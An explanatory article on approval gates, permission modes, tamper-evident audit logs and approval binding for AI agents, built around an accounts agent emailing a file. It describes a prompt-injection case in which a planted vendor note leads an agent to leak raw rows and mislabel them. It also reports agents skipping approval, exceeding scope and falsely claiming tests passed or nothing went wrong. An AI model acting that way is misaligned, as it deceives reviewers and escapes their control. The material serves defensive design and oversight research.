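# Human approval of AI agent actions and tamper-evident audit logs

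## How an agent asks for approval and what gets logged

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands and sending email. Some of those actions are hard to undo, so many agents stop before certain steps and ask a person for permission. The surrounding software usually also keeps an audit log, a running record of what the agent proposed, who or what approved it, and what happened next. Approval is meant to prevent bad actions, while the log is used to reconstruct any that still occur and to establish who was responsible.

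Suppose a user at a small firm tells an accounts agent to send the firm's external auditor summary totals only. The agent prepares a file, `report.csv`, and asks to email it to the auditor. Nobody could tell from the file name alone whether the file holds five totals or four thousand individual payments with names attached.

### From proposal to log entry

The model can send an email only by producing a tool call, a structured request consisting of a tool name and arguments. Here the call names an email tool, and its arguments are the auditor's address and the attachment `report.csv`. Ordinary software called the harness runs the agent in a loop, passing the conversation to the model, running whatever tool the model requests, and feeding the result back.

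Before it runs a call, the harness checks it. Anthropic documents the order of these checks for its Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the harness of its coding agent Claude Code:

1. Hooks, small programs that the developer supplies, inspect the call and can block it.
2. Deny rules block any call that matches them, whatever the other settings allow.
3. Ask rules send a matching call directly to step 6, even in the most permissive mode.
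4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session, may approve the call or pass it on.
5. Allow rules approve any call that matches them.
6. A callback, a function that the developer writes, receives whatever remains and can put the question to a person.

A developer would build the approval gate, where an action waits until a reviewer accepts or refuses it, at step 6. This is the last step, and a call that any earlier step has approved never reaches it. Anthropic warns developers that the harness will silently bypass permission checks in the callback for such calls. If the firm's developer adds the email tool to the allow rules to avoid annoying prompts about routine mail, `report.csv` will also be sent without a prompt.

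If the call reaches the gate, the harness pauses and displays a request. Once the reviewer clicks approve, the harness hands the message to the mail server and returns the server's reply to the model. The call is then logged. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the manual for its coding agent Codex, lists the relevant log events as of May 2026. One records whether the call was approved or denied and whether that decision came from a user or from the configuration. Another records how long the tool ran, whether it succeeded, and a snippet of its output.

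Codex exports these events only if someone turns the export on, and even then it redacts the text of the user's prompts by default. For the accounts agent, the exported log would record that a person approved an email and that the email went out, but it would omit the instruction "summary totals only", so an investigator could not tell from the log that anything had gone wrong. Codex may still keep a transcript on the user's own machine. OpenAI (2026) describes how the company's own staff run Codex and gives a configuration that includes prompt text in the export. The company reasons that conventional security logs record that a file changed or a connection opened, but leave defenders to work out what the user intended.

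### Who controls each part

The model determines the arguments of the call and any explanation that accompanies it. Its developer shapes this output through training, but an attacker can also steer it by planting text in a document or web page that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. Whoever built or deployed the agent controls the harness, which determines whether the call needs approval, what the reviewer sees, what runs afterwards and what the log records. The reviewer only decides whether to approve the call. The log operator, who runs the storage, controls whether the entry is kept unaltered. If the agent runs on a laptop, the log operator may be the laptop's owner.

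OpenAI points out in a post on automated review that the acting agent is optimized to complete its task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. This is a good reason to keep the model out of the approval decision.

The harness is a subtler problem because it often both shows the request and records the answer. Suppose it shortens the prompt to "Send summary to auditor?" and then logs that the user approved an email with `report.csv` attached. The entry is true, but an investigator would wrongly conclude that the user saw the file name. The log could not correct this mistake because the harness that displayed the prompt also wrote the log.

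*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes a milder version of this, found while examining five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" setting on, the system sometimes went ahead without asking, and in one case it created an email draft. The browser's developer console showed that the call was tagged `approvalRequired: false`. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The mechanism remains a guess, because a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence and the harness is closed-source. A draft is far less serious than a sent message, but the interface did not notify the user that the call had skipped approval.

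### Hashes, and what "tamper-evident" means

Even an accurate log entry is useful only if nobody rewrites it later. The usual defence starts with a hash, a short fixed-length value that is computed from data and changes if the data changes.

You can compute a toy fingerprint of a record with pencil and paper. You replace each letter with its place in the alphabet, multiply it by its position in the record, add up the results and keep the last two digits. For DENIED the sum is 4×1 + 5×2 + 14×3 + 9×4 + 5×5 + 4×6 = 141, so the fingerprint is 41. Someone writes down 41 and puts it in a drawer. If the log operator later changes the entry to ALLOWED, the sum becomes 294 and the fingerprint 94. Anyone who compares 94 with the number in the drawer can tell that the record has changed.

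The toy hash is easy to fool because it has only a hundred possible fingerprints. A forger who writes ALLOWED OC, as though a reviewer had added initials, gets a sum of 441 (ignoring the space) and a fingerprint of 41 again. Real hash functions are much harder to fool. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, enough for roughly 10<sup>77</sup> fingerprints, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs that share one.

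A log with this kind of protection is tamper-evident, meaning that changes can be detected, but not tamper-proof, which would mean that changes are impossible. The operator could still edit the entry, and the edit was detected only because a copy of the old fingerprint was stored where the operator could not reach it. If the 41 had been in the next column of the same database, the operator could have replaced it with 94 and left no mismatch. A hash chain extends the check from one record to a whole log by having each record's hash also cover the hash of the record before it.

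A hash also doesn't show whether the entry was true when it was written. If the harness wrote "approved by user" for a call that no user saw, the hash protects that false entry just as it would a true one.

### How current agents ask

Products differ in how often they ask a person for approval, and the defaults changed considerably during 2026. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems as of April. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent ran, 16 let users limit what the agent could reach, and 14 let users write policies, with many products combining these controls.

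The simplest method is for the agent to ask the user before each action. Among the agents that Michael and Roesner tried, ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode applied this most strictly. It required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. Codex instead works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces, and by default asks only when it needs to edit files outside its workspace or use the network.

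With plan approval, the agent does its research first, then presents a list of intended steps. In Claude Code, the user can then approve the plan and review each edit, approve the plan and leave later decisions to an automated check, or ask the agent to keep planning. With the second option, a single approval covers actions whose details have not yet been decided.

Standing rules allow or forbid a whole class of calls in advance. An organisation might allow any command that only reads a code repository and forbid another command outright. OpenAI also lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

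In automated review, a second model replaces the human reviewer. OpenAI's version for Codex doesn't change the sandbox, and *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Anthropic's version, auto mode, sends actions such as shell commands and network requests to a classifier, which allows or blocks each one. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to prompting the user.

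The accounts agent would be a difficult case for auto mode. Anthropic says that when Claude Code itself queries the classifier, it sends the user's messages and most tool calls but removes tool results, so that hostile text in a file cannot manipulate the verdict. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that the agent's own prose is also removed, because the agent might otherwise persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. The classifier would therefore receive the words "summary totals only" and the name `report.csv`, but might have no way to check whether the file contains only summary totals. It does treat a restriction stated in conversation as grounds to block, but the harness does not store that restriction as a rule, and the restriction can be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee,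 but a deny rule on the email tool would block every legitimate message to the auditor as well as this one.

Claude Code has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out as follows:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
| :--- | :--- |
| Manual | Reads only |
| Accept edits | Reads, file edits and common filesystem commands |
| Plan | Reads, plus commands that the classifier approves when auto mode is available |
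| Auto | Everything, with background safety checks |
| Don't ask | Only tools that the user approved beforehand |
| Bypass permissions | Everything |

A few actions, such as deleting critical system folders, escape automatic approval even in the last mode.

Until the summer of 2026, new Claude Code sessions started in Manual mode. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on March 24 and opened it to all users on July 10 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On August 7, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, partly because users were already approving 97% of prompts. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the switch on the day it happened. An October 22 update extended the default to most Claude apps on those plans from the following week. According to Anthropic's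 November 2026 documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

Agents built with the SDK are an exception. They start in Manual, and the harness denies any call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or the developer's callback approves it. An accounts agent built this way asks a person for approval only if someone has written code for it to do so.

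OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), the Chinese edition of its guide as of September 2026, recommends that users begin most tasks in a mode that asks for approval before the agent acts outside the workspace. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users must enable automated review or full access in the settings before that option appears in the menu.

These changes have made part of the April survey out of date. Wang and colleagues found no production system that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, and took this as a sign that industry had settled on human judgement. Auto mode, which was then a few weeks old, does something very close to this kind of checking, and four months later it was the default in a major product.

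### When an approval means something

Suppose, all the same, that the request about `report.csv` reaches a person, who clicks approve. For that click to be a meaningful approval, four conditions have to hold:

- **The reviewer had the relevant facts.** Here these are the contents of the file and the instruction to send totals only.
- **The reviewer could understand them in the time available.** Four thousand rows in a small scrolling window, two minutes before a meeting, do not qualify.
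- **The reviewer could refuse with effect.** A refusal has to stop the email, and it has to stop the agent from uploading the same file to a shared folder instead. After its automated reviewer denies a request, Codex instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, which is helpful but is still only an instruction to a model.
- **The reviewer approved the action that then ran.** If the agent rewrites `report.csv` between the click and the sending, the approval belonged to a different file.

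A rubber stamp is an approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the request contained. An approval can meet all four conditions and still be a rubber stamp, because the reviewer may not read any of the facts on the screen. An approval can also fail the conditions without being a rubber stamp, as when an attentive reviewer approves a list of payments because the prompt showed only a file name, but would have refused if it had named the payments.

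The definition depends on how the reviewer would have handled a different request, but a log entry records only how they handled this one. If `report.csv` contained only totals, a careful reviewer and an inattentive one would leave identical entries.

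## What a reviewer needs to see

Even a careful reviewer cannot catch a mistake without the fact that would expose it, though a reviewer who has all the facts may still ignore them. In the case of `report.csv`, the missing fact lies several steps before the request.

### A permitted email that breaks the restriction

The example comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their version, the restriction is the same, but the agent also has to reconcile supplier invoices. Partway through, it reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to email the file.

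The email breaks the restriction only because of how the agent made the attachment earlier in the session. The reviewer can check every part of this request and find nothing wrong, because the user allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and `report.csv` is an ordinary name for a report.

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if the proposed call and its arguments are enough to reveal it, as with a transfer to a prohibited recipient. In a cumulative violation, the call looks permitted on its own, and a reviewer can recognise the problem only by relating it to earlier steps. Highlighting the recipient on the approval screen would help a reviewer catch the prohibited transfer, but not the cumulative violation involving `report.csv`.

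Cumulative violations can also arise when no file is involved. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes purchases that each comply with a spending rule but together exceed the daily limit. If the limit is $500 and an agent asks three times to spend $200, a reviewer who sees one request at a time has no reason to refuse the third, even though it brings the total to $600. Each request would have to show a running total, which the software would have to track for the right person or account, and across sessions if the limit spans them.

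### The information in the request

The request should quote the user's original restriction word for word. Without it, a reviewer can tell whether the agent may send email but not whether this email is what the user wanted. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Several described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too.

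A paraphrase of the instruction could omit an important word. If the harness shortened "summary totals only" to "send the auditor a summary", a file with totals at the top and four thousand payments below might seem acceptable. Even an exact quotation can go out of date, because people may change their requirements after seeing partial results, as Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. The request should therefore quote later amendments as well.

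The reviewer also needs to see the exact tool and arguments. A prompt such as "Send summary to auditor?" hides errors the reviewer could otherwise spot at a glance, like a mistyped address, an extra recipient or the wrong attachment. The screen should take the tool and arguments from the recorded call, because the agent's description of it may differ. A separate mechanism has to ensure that the approved call is the one that runs.

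A reviewer can see a command's exact arguments and still not know what it will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, the problem was partly due to an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. One report concerned `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. In another example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, and the prompt displayed a chain of shell commands that tested for the file, edited it and searched the result. Because people chose to publish these reports, the proportion of 31 in 290 does not measure how often prompts are uninformative in ordinary use.

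Cumulative violations like the one in `report.csv` stay invisible unless the reviewer can see where the data came from. Software outside the agent has to track this. In the system that Hossain and colleagues built, a recorder captures each call as it runs, and a tracker maintains a graph of which files derive from which. A new file inherits the ancestry of every input that the tracker observed:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

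Here z′ is the new file, z₁ to zₖ are its inputs, and L is the set of recorded ancestors. Suppose the agent copies invoice rows into `temp.csv` and later copies that file to `report.csv`. The raw invoices are still among the ancestors of `report.csv`, even though they don't appear in its name or in the latest step.

This rule is deliberately cautious. In our example, even a file with five legitimate totals would inherit the same ancestry, because it also derives from the raw invoices. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the agent did with the rows as well as where they came from. The reviewer should refuse if an event records "selected raw rows", but "summed amounts by supplier" may be what the user asked for.

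The request should also describe the effect in plain language and state whether anyone can undo it. Otherwise the reviewer cannot tell a mistake that takes a minute to fix from a permanent one. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine the outcome, 31% described harm that was easy to repair, 29% harm that took substantial effort to repair, and 40% harm that was at least partly permanent. Backups cannot undo a leak once a recipient has read the file. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners already weigh reversibility when they decide, and suggest that prompts show whether a rollback is possible and how it would work.

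A system can sometimes show the actual effect of file changes instead of predicting it. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes in a staging area. The user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, then decides whether to make the changes permanent. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they remained in staging, where the user could still reject them. Staging would work for the writing of `report.csv`, but the mail server cannot take back the email, so the reviewer needs the facts about it in advance.

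Lastly, the request should show what is unknown, because a reviewer will easily mistake missing evidence for evidence that all is well. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues designed returns "unknown" if its record of the relevant history is incomplete. If the record is complete, it returns "violation" when the projected effect breaks the user's policy and "allowed" when it does not. Similarly, if some rows in `report.csv` came from a tool that the recorder does not cover, the request should mark their origin as unknown instead of just showing no warning.

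Some missing facts lie outside the session. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) concerns calls that break an organisation's rules when the agent's context lacks the facts needed to recognise the violation. Suppose the firm replaced its auditor last week and recorded the change only in its contracts database. Even if the conversation and event log were complete, a reviewer who saw everything the agent saw would still approve sending confidential figures to the former auditor. The approval system would have to check the database or tell the reviewer that it had not checked the recipient's current status.

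### Four approval screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested how much such information helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them malicious, making 960 decisions in all. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement, with workflows of up to 12 steps.

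The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action, and another version added the exact tool arguments. The chronological log added the user's original restriction and every earlier event in time order. The last screen, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them according to four design principles:

- Restate the user's intent by quoting the original restriction.
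- Bind the review to the exact action, and check again if the arguments change.
- Combine the pending action and its relevant history into one statement of the consequence.
- Link each claim to the events that support it, and show gaps in the evidence as gaps.

For `report.csv`, the ledger displayed this line just above the buttons: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." It then showed that the email would send the file to the approved auditor. It did not label the email a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the consequence with the restriction.

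The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of malicious requests that reviewers approved.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension | Median decision time |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Conventional prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
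| Chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Consent ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The unsafe approval rate fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log. It was another 8.3 points lower with the ledger, which reorganised the same facts, but it is uncertain how much the ledger helped, or whether it helped at all. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

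The log added the restriction and the event history at the same time, so we cannot tell from the study which mattered more.

Reviewers approved fewer malicious requests with the ledger than with the conventional prompt (29 versus 66). This was not mainly because they refused more requests of every kind, since refusals of benign requests rose by less, from 10 to 17. The comparison between the log and the ledger was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful loss of legitimate approvals. Reviewers also took about twice as long with the ledger as with the conventional prompt, and they rated the work as considerably more demanding. They were about five seconds faster per decision with the ledger than with the log.

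Even with the ledger, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the malicious requests. The ledger gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the ledger. The researchers suspect that one sentence compresses such a chain too much and that a step-by-step derivation might work better.

The volunteers judged invented scenarios, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory because they had not registered it in advance. Half of the requests were malicious, but in real use bad requests are rare, so reviewers have less reason to expect one. These percentages are therefore better for comparing the screens than for predicting how an accounts department would perform.

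The study also assumed that the ledger's statements were correct. In a separate test without human participants, the monitor behind the ledger examined 120 violating actions. It detected 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. It detected 95% of the local violations but only 86% of the cumulative ones.

This test also gives some evidence about which facts matter. The monitor detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 48 when the researchers removed the links between files and 51 when event records were incomplete. When they removed the comparison with the user's policy, detections fell to 30 and false alerts rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. A general warning about sensitive data was a poor substitute for the user's own restriction, at least for a software monitor.

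### Why a plausible process persuades

Many agents show users a trace, a running list of the steps the agent has taken. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, ran three studies on how well people find errors in these traces, using Magentic-UI, an interface for agents that operate a web browser. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two studies.

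In the opening study, participants used the standard trace, which combines step descriptions, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent could not find the child price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. On another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two.

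The researchers then tried three shorter presentations of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the main steps, a text summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised the agent's wrong answers in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each presentation was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

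For the final study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants used both this design and the standard one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify an error with the new design, compared with 271 seconds with the standard one. Overall accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, a difference of two correct decisions out of 48. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each design, but their confidence when they missed an error was higher with the new one, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. With so few participants, the size of these effects is uncertain.

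When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Judging the process this way tests the agent's plan but not its execution, though it is a natural way to judge a colleague's work. An agent can choose the right website and open the right page, then miss half the entries because it never scrolls down. A flowchart would show the sensible visit to the page but not the missed entries.

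A reviewer who asks "Is this how I would have done it?" would also answer yes for the accounts agent, because reading the invoices, preparing a report and emailing it to the auditor is the correct process whether the report contains totals or raw rows. The reviewer would do better to check what is in the report.

Visible evidence can also reassure people. Some participants gave the supporting screenshots as a reason for accepting an incorrect answer, and some did not look at every screenshot for a claim. Others checked the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, but the error was elsewhere.

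The two studies had different results on confidence. In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. This may be because the ledger's statements were correct and left the judgement to the reviewer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues placed a green check mark next to each requirement recorded as complete in the agent's trace, even if the trace was wrong. They suspect these marks contributed to the false confidence. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it is a good reason to be careful with check marks that depend on the agent's own account.

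### The agent's explanation and the recorded facts

An agent can usually explain its request in fluent prose, which is much easier to read than a list of events. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines how much such prose leaves out. It compares coding agents' final reports with logs of their tool calls, using a collection of 5,851 sessions with real developers.

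On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of the omission is unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and a report that listed them all would be as long as the log. But reports left out so much that a language model given only the report could recover about a fifth of the log's contents, even when these were reduced to broad types such as reading, writing and running commands.

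When an agent had followed its original plan, its report tended to match what it had done, but the further it had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead of the work. This is especially unhelpful for reviewers, who most need an accurate account when the agent has changed course. The data do not show why this happens, and they are not evidence that the agents intended to deceive.

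Some reports claimed results that nobody had checked. One stated that all tests had passed, although the log showed searches through the test files but no test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not reliably estimate how common such claims are, because the language model they used to compare claims with the log agreed poorly with human coding and erred in the agents' favor.

These were reports on finished work, and an explanation attached to a single pending action might be more complete, though it would still come from the same model, with the same weaknesses. Among the file-misuse reports that described the agent's reaction, Zhong and colleagues found that 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and 11% gave a false account. One agent had just erased a file when it stated that no problems had occurred. The analysis covers only published failures, so it doesn't measure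 how often agents do this in general, but it does show that an agent's reassurance is weak evidence when something has gone wrong.

An attacker makes the problem worse. The vendor's note that caused the agent to copy invoice rows could also contain an instruction to describe the attachment as "summary totals for the auditor". The reviewer would then be judging the attachment by a description the attacker wrote. The recorder behind the ledger therefore captures the actual calls, arguments and effects, and never uses the agent's account of them.

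A reviewer can rarely tell from recorded facts alone why the agent did something. The log might show that the agent selected individual payments but not that it assumed the auditor needed them to resolve a discrepancy. In the trace studies, participants valued the list of assumptions and sometimes used it to find errors. It therefore makes sense to keep the agent's explanation, labeled as the agent's claim, next to the recorded facts. If the agent describes the attachment as totals and the record shows four thousand rows, the contradiction is a good reason to refuse.

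### Full logs and summaries

A complete log is the safest source for an investigator, but it is too long for a reviewer who has half a minute to decide. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, while 58% wanted persistent records or audit logs. These answers are compatible because people may want a record they can consult later without wanting to read all of it before each approval.

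Language models also struggle with long records, which matters if a model chooses which events a reviewer sees. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models on finding decisions that a user should verify, such as a change to how a program calculates a score. In the part of the test based on real coding sessions, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of cases, but only 42% of the longest third.

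The researchers then used fixed rules, without a language model, to group related events into a graph in which every item kept a link to its source. On average, the graph helped the three models locate evidence at every input length, and it raised the 42% figure by about 11 points. But finding the evidence did not always lead to a better understanding of it. One of the eight models located more of the relevant code but became no better at identifying which requirements were missing.

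Sun and colleagues measured how models read records, so their work supports organised evidence for human reviewers only indirectly. It does agree with the approval study on one point, which is that a summary should lead back to its sources. For `report.csv`, such a request might look like this:

| Information | What the reviewer sees |
| :--- | :--- |
| User's restriction | "Summary totals only" |
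| Exact action | Email `report.csv` to the external auditor's address |
| Origin of the data | 4,000 payment rows, copied from the supplier invoices without totalling |
| Effect | The auditor receives individual payments with names, and nobody can recall the email |
| Not known | Whether the auditor has asked for individual payments |
| Agent's explanation | "This is the summary for the auditor" |

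Each entry in the table would link to the event or document it is based on. A reviewer could read the table in a few seconds and would have a clear reason to refuse approval.

The table could be wrong. If the tracker missed the copying step and the origin line read "totals by supplier", the reviewer would probably approve the email more readily than with no summary. Hossain and colleagues propose a study of this risk in which some summaries are deliberately false or incomplete, to measure how often reviewers open the evidence and notice the problem.

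## Tying the approval to the action that runs

If the agent can still rewrite `report.csv` after the reviewer approves it, the approval applies only to the file name, and the review achieves nothing even if the reviewer had all of these facts.

An agent's action can change after a reviewer approves it. Approval binding is meant to prevent this through a technical link that makes the approval valid only for the exact action the reviewer saw. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) were able to measure binding in eight agent harnesses and found that four allowed the action to change after approval. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes similar failures in coding agents.

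### The binding procedure

Designs differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. **Describe the action completely.** The harness writes a record containing the tool, every argument, a hash of each file involved, an expiry time and a one-time number, which it will never issue again.
2. **Encode the record.** The harness turns the record into text by fixed rules, so that the same record always produces the same text.
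3. **Hash the text.** SHA-256 gives one short value that depends on every field.
4. **Build the screen from the same record.** The agent's own description doesn't go into the record, and the screen labels it as the agent's claim.
5. **Have the approval cover the hash.** When the reviewer clicks approve, the reviewer's device signs the hash with a private key that the agent cannot use, or a server outside the agent's reach stores the hash with the approval.
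6. **Check again at execution.** The harness rebuilds the record from the action it is about to run and recomputes the hash. It refuses if the hash differs, the time has expired or the number has already served.

For the accounts agent, the encoded record might look like this, with line breaks added for reading:

```
{"args":{"attachment":"report.csv","body":"Totals attached.",
"to":"auditor@example.com"},"expires":"2026-11-20T14:05:00Z",
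"files":{"report.csv":"48"},"number":"7731","tool":"send_email"}
```

A full record would also name the person, the agent and the session, as the token design in *Approval Laundering* does, so that nobody can reuse an approval from one session in another. If the screen shows the user's restriction and the origin of the data, the record should include those too. Otherwise the hash would not cover the facts on which the reviewer based the approval.

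The encoding needs fixed rules because software can write the same data in many ways. One program might put the recipient before the attachment, or add a space after each comma, and the hash would change even though the action was the same. Kodathala and colleagues use a published standard, RFC 8785, which specifies the order of the fields and the spacing.

The 48 is a fingerprint of the file, computed with the pencil-and-paper method from earlier. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the file has a single row containing the supplier name BOLT. Its sum is 2×1 + 15×2 + 12×3 + 20×4 = 148, which gives 48. If the agent changes that row to BOLD, the sum and the fingerprint are both 84. The rebuilt record contains 84 where the approved one had 48, so the hash of the whole record no longer matches, and the harness does not send the email. With SHA-256, changing one row in four thousand also changes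 the fingerprint and stops the email.

If the email tool reopens the file after the harness's final check, the agent may have rewritten it in between. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) states the general point: "Authorization binding is not equivalent to execution binding." The simplest fix is to save a copy of the file when writing the record, show the reviewer that copy and send the same one. The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues does this for calls, executing only the call it stored. *PACE* (2026) extends the idea to files and other resources, which must be exactly the ones the authorisation names when the action runs.

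All of this assumes that the agent cannot interfere with the software doing the checking. Kodathala and colleagues put their gateway on a separate machine, which also holds the credentials for services such as the mail server. A harness on the agent's own machine can follow the same steps, but an agent that can edit the harness can also remove the check.

### Expiry and single use

An approval should expire because circumstances can change while the action stays the same. A reviewer who approves the email at two o'clock may learn at three that the auditor has resigned. How long an approval should last depends on the task. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes an earlier gateway that accepts a user's signed message for 300 seconds by default. That limit applies to instructions, and five minutes could be too short for an approval if the reviewer must read a long attachment first.

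The one-time number stops the harness from sending the same email twice under one approval. The harness must check the number and mark it as used in one indivisible operation. If it did these separately and two copies of a request arrived together, it might find the number unused for both.

Lost replies complicate this. If the connection drops after the mail server accepts the report but before the harness receives the reply, the harness can't tell whether the report was sent. Retrying might send it twice, and assuming success might leave it unsent. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats a missing receipt as an unknown outcome, not as a failure, and requires the caller to find out what happened to the original attempt before doing anything else. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026), retries of the same confirmation share one authorisation record, because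 otherwise a single click could create several permissions.

For `report.csv`, the checks would work out as follows:

| What happens after the click | What the harness does |
| :--- | :--- |
| One row of the file changes | Refuses, because the file hash differs |
| A second recipient appears | Refuses, because the arguments differ |
| The agent asks to send the same email again | Refuses, because the number has already served |
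| The expiry time passes before sending | Refuses, because the approval has lapsed |
| The auditor's mailbox starts forwarding to a colleague | Sends the email, because nothing in the record differs |

Binding also does not help when the reviewer approves a bad request. If the raw invoice rows were already in the file when the reviewer approved it, the hash covers them and the harness sends the file exactly as approved.

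Kodathala and colleagues tested their gateway in 27,108 scripted trials and on 609 attack cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack. The gateway stopped attempts to substitute another action or reuse an approval. These attempts always succeeded when approvals weren't tied to a specific action. The researchers wrote both the gateway and the scripted attacks, so the results are better evidence that the mechanism works as designed than that it can't be bypassed.

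### The precedent in European payment rules

Banks faced this problem before developers of AI agents did. When someone pays online, the bank may ask for a code from an app or a text message. If that code proved only that the customer was present, a thief who intercepted it could use it for a different payment.

Article 5 ("Dynamic linking") of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) requires the payment provider to make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and requires the authentication code to be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, so a code for a €40 payment to a bookshop can't be used for a €4,000 payment to a thief. Article 4 requires the provider to accept each code only once.

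Article 5 also requires the provider to protect the integrity of the information it displays to the payer at every stage from generating the code to using it. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, but its preamble mentions one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible ways to comply.

The rule also applies to agents, except that an agent's approval has to cover every argument and the contents of the files. In a payment, the amount and the payee matter most, and both fit on a phone screen, but an email has no equivalent pair of facts. Covering only the recipient and the attachment's name would have left the changed row in `report.csv` undetected.

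The regulation also allows for payments whose final amount is not yet known. For such card payments, the code is specific to the amount the payer has agreed to have blocked. Approval for an agent that books travel at changing prices could work the same way, by fixing the seller and setting a maximum price.

### When the screen and the signed content differ

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit was moving funds between two of its own wallets. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve the transfer by signing it, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), which reprints a New York Times report.

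According to the MSMT, a group of eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, the attackers had altered the interface of the outside wallet service that Bybit used for signing. The signers saw a routine internal transfer, but they approved a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet.

The signatures were valid and covered the transaction that ran. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), which supports the wallet software, stated that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in its smart contracts, the programs that control the wallets. The fault was a mismatch between the signed content and what the screen showed, so a system that only compared the approved hash with the executed action would not have detected it.

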